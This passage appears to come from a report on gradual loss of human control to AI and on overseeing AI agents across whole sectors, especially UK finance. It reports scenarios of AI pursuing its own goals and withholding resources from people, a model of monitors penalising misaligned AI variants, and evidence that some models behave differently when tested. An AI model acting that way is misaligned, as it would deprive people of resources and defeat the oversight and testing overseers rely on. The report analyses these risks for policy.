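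Davidson then built the best case against his own view. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so truthful products lose sales. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over more decisions, and governments can't verify one another's AI systems without access to secret training data. They end up relying on systems that use over 99% of their output for worthless goals of their own. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, partly because employees and leaders would have strong reasons to want truthful advice.

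AI could also help people keep control. Davidson suggests that companies could have millions of AIs research alignment, so that AI which starts out fairly well aligned would help make its successors better aligned. The gradual scenario depends on mild misalignment, which might then not last long. But one of Kulveit's co-authors thinks that even if firms know how to make AI safe, the safer version may perform worse, and competition may stop them from using it.

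*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how, if checking falls behind, the result could be a "Hollow Economy" in which AI agents produce large amounts of measured output that does people little good. The paper also identifies forces that could prevent this, including the use of AI to teach people skills they once learned on the job, so that they can still judge the work. Shared systems for verifying results and clear liability for failures would also help. All of this depends on checking the work being much easier than doing it, which is true of a mathematical proof but much less so of a company's long-term strategy.

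### Formal models and measurements

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when people would stay at least as well off as before AI if the AI did not care about them at all. The model treats humanity and AI as two parties that divide a fixed stock of resources. It uses three quantities:

- h, the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before;
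- θ, the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people;
- γ, the damage that people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output.

The AI will agree to leave people better off than before only if

h < (1 − θ) + γ.

The term 1 − θ is the share of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation. Suppose that AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need 20% of them to keep their earlier standard of living, and that people cannot damage the AI. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without people, it still comes out ahead after leaving them that 20%. If it would lose only 10%, it has no reason to leave them that much unless people could also destroy more than another 10% of its output. Even when a good bargain is possible, an AI with enough bargaining power can hold people below that standard.

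Mohseni agrees that economic growth reduces the share of resources needed to support people, but argues that an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them still loses something by leaving them any. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell sharply after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although a richer country could easily have afforded to keep them. Christiano's calculation is compatible with this argument because he assumes AI that works for human owners. On both accounts, alignment has to secure for people the resources that their economic usefulness secures now.

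Another of Mohseni's results supports Critch's concern about competition. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, aligned variants survive only when the expected penalty for misalignment at least equals the share of resources they leave to people. If that share is 20% and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants, the monitors have to take at least 40% of the resources of those they catch. Sceptics dispute the model's assumptions that, as AI grows more capable, it will need people less and people will be less able to penalise it.

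Gradual improvements in AI could also displace people suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms combine people and machines. If firms mix the two, the human share can fall smoothly as AI improves. But if an industry has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, a small improvement that makes machine production cheaper can drive out the human firms all at once. Anyone tracking average employment in such an industry might get very little warning.

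Measurements so far show conditions that such scenarios would need, but not that the scenarios have begun. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) finds that organisations are adopting AI, that it attracts large and concentrated investment, and that data centres use substantial amounts of electricity. It also concludes that labour-market data don't show human work disappearing, and that people are moving towards supervision and judgement. Very few British financial firms let AI agents act on their own. Better evidence for a production web would be a steady rise in the share of automated firms' sales made to other automated firms, and a fall in the share of their profits reaching human owners.

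## Overseeing a sector instead of a single firm

Regulators usually check automated decision systems one firm at a time. A bank tests its lending model, and a trading firm sets limits on its algorithms. These checks catch many faults, but much of the harm in finance, rental housing and supply chains comes from interactions between firms whose own systems work as intended.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the whole UK financial system, applied this point to AI agents in November 2026. According to Business Quarter, the FPC warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to react, even if each agent pursued its intended objective. For example, an agent that moves a customer's savings to whichever bank pays the most serves that customer well, but if millions of customers have one,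 a bank whose rate falls slightly behind could lose much of its funding in an afternoon.

### Why every model can pass its own test

Suppose a supervisor accepts any model of loan losses with a typical error of up to 5%. Fifty banks of equal size each have a model with a typical error of 4%, so they all pass. The error for the sector as a whole is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N),

where σ is the typical error of one bank's model, N is the number of banks, and ρ is the correlation between any two banks' errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0, the mistakes mostly cancel out, and the sector's error is below 0.6%. If ρ is 0.5, it is 2.9%. If all the banks make the same mistake, ρ is 1 and the sector's error is the full 4%. No bank can calculate ρ from its own records, so even an honest and competent test leaves it out.

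Examining firms one at a time can also miss harmful feedback loops. Suppose 40 funds follow the same selling rule, and each fund's sales have a loop gain of 0.02, meaning that a 1% fall in prices leads the fund to sell enough to lower prices by another 0.02%. A supervisor who examines one fund finds that its rule turns a 1% fall into a harmless 1.02%. Together the funds have a loop gain of 0.8, and their repeated rounds of selling turn the same 1% fall into a 5% fall.

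Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same trigger, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. Regulators therefore need to ask whether each firm uses its models well and whether the agents' combined behaviour can be observed and contained across the financial system.

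Breeden also thinks it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve every action an agent takes. If a firm's agents take 200,000 actions a day and each check takes 30 seconds, the firm needs more than 200 people who do nothing else. Even if those people made no mistakes, they would not see that other firms' agents were taking the same actions.

Legal liability has the same gap. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, told MPs that a human agent who exceeds their instructions is personally liable, but an AI agent is not a legal person. He stressed that he is not a lawyer, but thought the bank using the AI agent would therefore be liable for whatever it did. This gives each bank a strong reason to control its agents. But if 40 banks' agents all stay within their instructions and together cause a crash, it is hard to say which bank is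 at fault.

### Eight instruments compared

| Instrument | What it observes | Who holds the power | How fast it acts | Crashes or drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector-wide monitoring | which systems firms use, and how alike their decisions are | regulators, through surveys and data requests | months to years | both |
| Joint stress tests and simulations | how firms react to one another | central banks, often with voluntary participants | a year or more per exercise | mainly crashes |
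| Circuit breakers and kill switches | sudden price moves or a faulty program | exchanges and trading firms | seconds to minutes | crashes |
| Supervision of critical suppliers | whether shared technology keeps working | finance ministries and financial regulators | years to set up | mainly crashes |
| Public control over an algorithm's rules | the rules and their results | sector regulators | a day to several years | both |
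| Limits on shared data | what information the software uses | courts, legislators and competition authorities | years | drift |
| Public aims in objective functions | the harm an agent's actions do to others | nobody yet | immediately, once built in | both, in theory |
| Tested manual fallback | whether the sector can run without the software | firms, to standards that regulators set | hours to days | crashes, and reversing drift |

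The fastest instruments deal only with crashes. A price that falls by 0.5% a month will never trigger a circuit breaker set at 7% a day, but it will fall by 26% over five years. Dealing with drift therefore requires slower instruments, most of which depend on good monitoring.

### Monitoring

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, published a report on monitoring AI in October 2025. It proposed indicators of cyber risk, similar behaviour in markets, weaknesses in models and data, and firms' dependence on outside suppliers. Most authorities were still at an early stage of this monitoring, and their different definitions of AI made their figures hard to compare.

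The FSB has since put more emphasis on what firms should do. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reported in June that the FSB was calling on financial institutions to create safeguards. In October 2026, the FSB completed the resulting sound practices, a set of 12 recommendations. Business Quarter says they cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. A firm can do all of these alone, which makes them practical, but a firm that does them well can still make the same decisions as its competitors.

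In the UK, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey firms' use of AI every two years. The survey shows how many firms use agents and what they allow the agents to do, but it cannot show whether the agents would all sell on the same morning. In the Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) asked whether regulators have the "visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms" to monitor and contain such collective behaviour, but did not claim that they do.

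Filling such a gap could take years, as experience with private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, suggests. In January 2023 Randall Kroszner, an external member of the FPC, told the Treasury Committee that the data on this market did not exist. In July 2026 he said that the Bank had made a lot of progress but still did not have all the data.

Overseers who found a problem would also have to decide what to do about it. Jonathan Hall, another external member, told MPs in 2025 that the Bank would tend to raise a concern first with the firms involved and then with regulators, according to the House of Commons. This approach is sensible for dealing with drift, but it would be far too slow in a crash.

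### The dispute over "wait and see"

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Breeden (2026) rejected this on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, citing the Bank's principles for managing models, its discussions with firms, a panel of outside experts, and research into how agents might herd. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee thought at the time that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

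The committee had asked for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable, and *Engaging with the machine* (Breeden, 2024) had already discussed their possible use for AI. She described how the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its existing work, but did not promise a dedicated test. The committee had also asked the Treasury to place the main AI and cloud suppliers under supervision by the end of 2026. No supplier had been named when Breeden wrote, more than a year after the rules were ready.

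The Bank was doing a lot, but most of it was research, guidance and meetings. The committee wanted measures that would require firms or suppliers to act. Since then, the Treasury has named four cloud suppliers, ahead of the committee's deadline, but the Bank has not announced a dedicated AI stress test.

The FPC's tone has also become more urgent. In the Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, it said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It still regarded the use of agents in the most important financial functions as limited, according to Business Quarter, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority.

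### Joint stress tests and simulations

An ordinary stress test measures whether one bank would survive a given shock. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England asks many firms how they would respond to a shock, and then how they would respond to one another.

Suppose ten funds are told that bond prices have fallen by 5%, and each says it would sell £1 billion of bonds. Any one fund could easily sell that much if it sold alone. The organisers add up the answers, estimate that £10 billion of sales would push prices down by another 7%, and go back to the funds with that figure. Some funds would now breach their own risk limits and have to sell more, which is a feedback loop that testing each fund separately would miss.

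The Bank is now running its second exercise of this kind, on private markets, and expects to finish in 2027. Participation is voluntary, but Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's director for financial stability strategy, told the Treasury Committee that all the major firms had agreed to take part. Kroszner said firms also benefit, because they learn which trades are crowded.

The scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which is different from testing AI systems that make decisions. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next exercise and that the Bank had made no decision. Results are therefore unlikely before 2028.

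When AI agents make the decisions, asking their owners may not be enough, since the owners may not know how the agents would respond. The Bank can instead test agents in a simulated market, as it and other central banks are doing in Project Logos. Breeden has also suggested a "digital twin" of the financial system, a detailed simulation of how its participants interact. But she cited evidence that some models behave differently when they are being tested, so a simulation that stays stable would be less reassuring. Studying drift would also require a simulation in which firms can enter, close and invest over many years.

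### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker stops trading in a whole market, while a kill switch stops a particular program or firm. Trading firms in Britain and the EU must already be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Breeden raised the possibility of a switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. On 30 September, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the governor wanted such a switch.

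A trading halt can itself cause panic. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Investors who expected a closure had a strong reason to sell before it. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days.

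The American rule has wider gaps, with limits at 7%, 13% and 20%. It halted trading on four days in March 2020, and prices did not reach the second limit on any of those days after trading resumed. This suggests that the Chinese rule failed partly because only two percentage points separated a short pause from a full closure. It does not prove that the American pauses helped, since nobody knows what would have happened without them.

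If AI agents normally do much of the buying, a switch that turns them all off would remove buyers as well as sellers, as happened when automated traders withdrew during the flash crash of 2010. A more selective switch would require data on which model generated each order, and exchanges do not routinely collect this.

### Supervising critical suppliers

If a shared supplier fails, many firms can fail with it. The FPC began monitoring this risk in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament created the powers for that oversight in 2023, and the regulators published detailed rules in November 2024.

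On 13 July 2026 the regulators began overseeing the first four "critical third parties", which are parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). These suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, similar to the broad principles for financial firms (Pinsent Masons, *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*). The Treasury expects to add more suppliers over time (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

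The EU moved sooner and named 19 suppliers in November 2025. British and European regulators agreed in January to cooperate on supervising them, as Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reported. The agreement matters because the same few companies serve both markets.

At the July hearing, MP Bobby Dean asked whether the Bank had the staff and knowledge to hold such companies to account. Benjamin replied that the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, has whole divisions of specialists. He also said he had no concerns about the four companies' openness, but this was a prediction, since supervision had begun only the day before.

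A more basic limitation is that the British regime deals with services that fail or are disrupted. Breeden's letter confirms that an AI supplier could fall under it on those grounds. But a model that runs without interruption and gives 30 banks the same bad advice has not failed in this sense. BlackRock's risk software Aladdin, for example, could run reliably and still lead investors to misjudge the same loans. To detect such errors, regulators would need to compare suppliers' advice with what later happened, which is not the main purpose of the six rules.

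### Changing the rules, the data or the objective

Regulators can also act on the algorithm itself. Officials can correct both sudden and slow faults in electricity markets because the rules are under public control, although this did not prevent drift in PJM's capacity auction. The rules of share indices are not under such control. The ECB is at least examining the risks from large share offerings and passive investing, in a special study in its *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026).

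Limits on shared data, such as those in the RealPage settlement, make it harder for software to coordinate competitors' prices. But a general ban on sharing data would harm supply chains, since a manufacturer that can see shops' sales is less likely to overreact to their orders. The Bank now publishes more figures on firms' combined positions in important UK markets so that each firm can manage its own risks. Firms can use these totals to spot crowded trades without learning what a particular rival will do next.

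The most ambitious idea is to put public aims into the agents' objective functions. Breeden mentioned this in both her letter and her speech as something for the Bank's simulation work to explore. In its simplest form, an agent would maximise

profit − λ × cost to others,

where λ is the weight on the public interest. Suppose that selling some bonds today instead of over a week would save a fund £1 million, but would push prices down and cost other investors £3 million. With λ at zero, the agent sells today. If λ is above one-third, it sells gradually.

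A fund that chose a positive λ on its own would earn less than its competitors, so regulators would probably have to impose one on every fund. They would also need a way to estimate the cost to others before each trade. Many language models have no single formula for a regulator to adjust, so the public aim would have to go into their instructions or training, and somebody would have to test whether it worked.

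Officials can also choose the wrong aim. Before 2008, international bank rules treated highly rated mortgage securities as very safe, which encouraged banks in many countries to hold them, and the banks then suffered losses together. An aim built into every agent could spread a similar mistake much faster. Even a sensible instruction such as "avoid selling when prices are falling" might make all the agents wait until they reached their limits and then sell together.

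### Running without the software

A fallback lets firms switch off a faulty system without stopping the service. Breeden asked whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from bare machines. She also cited Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, as an example of arrangements that let one institution take over another's basic functions. In July the FPC raised a similar idea, a "stand-in facility" that would provide a minimum level of service.

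These proposals are mostly a response to cyberattacks and faulty updates, such as the 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike. They would also help with a bad pricing or trading model. But an untested fallback may not work when needed, as Europe's electricity exchanges found when their emergency messages named the wrong cables.

Practice drills are expensive because firms have to keep people who can do the work and accept worse decisions while they do it. But drills also give firms a rare chance to compare human decisions with the software's. If a retailer's staff placed the orders for a random tenth of products for one month a year, the firm could see how their orders differed from the software's and whether small suppliers did better or worse. The drills would also preserve skills the firm would need to reverse a slow change.

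### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, the broadest law on AI so far, places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Most of these are uses that could harm individuals, so the category includes few of the systems that steer whole sectors.

| Use | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a person is creditworthy | yes |
| Pricing life or health insurance for a person | yes |
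| Recruiting and managing workers | yes |
| Safety components in electricity, gas or water supply | yes |
| Trading shares or setting the rules of an index | no |
| Clearing an electricity market or bidding in it | generally no |
| Setting rents, petrol prices or retail prices | no |
| Ranking sellers or shopping for a customer | no |
| Ordering stock or matching lorries with loads | no |

Other EU laws cover some of the missing uses, including algorithmic trading in shares and energy. The AI Act also excludes simple software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have applied to portfolio insurance.

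An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, gave firms more time to prepare. It postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Three of the Act's duties come close to covering combined effects:

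- Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. This is a feedback loop, but the duty concerns one system at a time. A lender that replaces its model every three months might also argue that no single version keeps learning.
- Developers must monitor high-risk systems in use and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. A developer can do this only with the data it has, which rarely includes its competitors' decisions.
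- Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The definition includes major effects on the EU market that can spread widely, so it could apply if many firms acted on one model's mistake. It would not apply to similar behaviour among many smaller models.

None of these duties requires anyone to assess the combined effects of different companies' systems in one sector. The Act's high-risk rules could make each bank's credit model fairer and more accurate while leaving the banks' models much alike.

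### The cost of making firms use different models

Requiring variety to counter algorithmic monoculture can make matters worse. Suppose the 50 banks in the earlier example all use the best available model, which has an error of 4%. The regulator then limits that model's market share, and the banks develop their own models, each with an error of 6%. Customers of every bank get worse decisions on an ordinary day.

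If the new errors are unrelated, the sector's overall error drops from 4% to about 0.8%. But banks that train their models on similar data will often make similar mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the sector's error is 4.3%, so both the individual banks and the sector are worse off than before. In this example, variety reduces the sector's error only if the correlation is below about 0.43.

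A regulator would therefore have to measure how differently the models behave, not just count suppliers. Ten suppliers that fine-tune the same underlying model may provide less variety than two banks that use the same model with different data and limits. Where the best model is far ahead of the others, it may be safer to let firms share it and require them to hold more capital or inventory in case it is wrong.

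### Measurable signs of drift

No authority has published an agreed set of signs that a sector is drifting. The author drew up the signs in this table from the cases in finance, electricity, supply chains, retail and housing.

| Measure | Possible sign of drift |
|---|---|
| Correlation between firms' forecasting errors | it rises while each firm's accuracy stays the same |
| Concentration among software suppliers, weighted by the decisions they influence | it is much higher than concentration among the firms themselves |
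| Share of the software's recommendations that staff accept | it approaches 100%, even in unusual cases |
| Share of sales that moves between firms in the week after a software update | it is large, although no firm changed its prices or products |
| Variance of orders divided by variance of final sales | it rises after firms adopt shared software |
| Closures among firms with similar costs and quality | firms that the software ranks lower close more often |
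| Outcomes for a random group that the system does not influence | they differ from the outcomes for everyone else |

The last measure is the most informative because it provides a baseline for measuring drift, which is usually missing. In the earlier example of performative prediction, a bank's interest rates raised defaults in one group from 60% to 64.3%. Suppose the bank had offered its standard rate to 1,000 randomly chosen applicants from that group. About 60% would have defaulted, with a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points. The 4.3-point gap would be large enough to show that the bank's own decisions were affecting defaults. The bank would lose some income on those loans, but a regulator could spread the loss by asking every large lender to offer its standard rate to a small random group.

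Randomisation is harder for effects that reach a whole market. A landlord can leave a few flats out of a pricing program, but if the program has raised rents throughout the city, those flats will probably have higher rents too. A regulator would have to compare cities that adopted the software at different times, and differences in local conditions could still distort the comparison.

Each of the other signs can have an innocent explanation. Staff may accept nearly every recommendation because the software is good, and low-ranked sellers may close because customers dislike them for reasons the data do not show. The evidence would be stronger if several signs worsened together after firms adopted a system, particularly if similar firms without the system showed no such change. Firms could also learn to satisfy a published measure, for instance by telling staff to reject one recommendation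 in ten at random, so regulators should check some of the underlying decisions.

Most of these comparisons need records from before a system became common. Regulators can collect such records in UK finance, where broadly autonomous agents are still rare, but no longer for American rents or German petrol.
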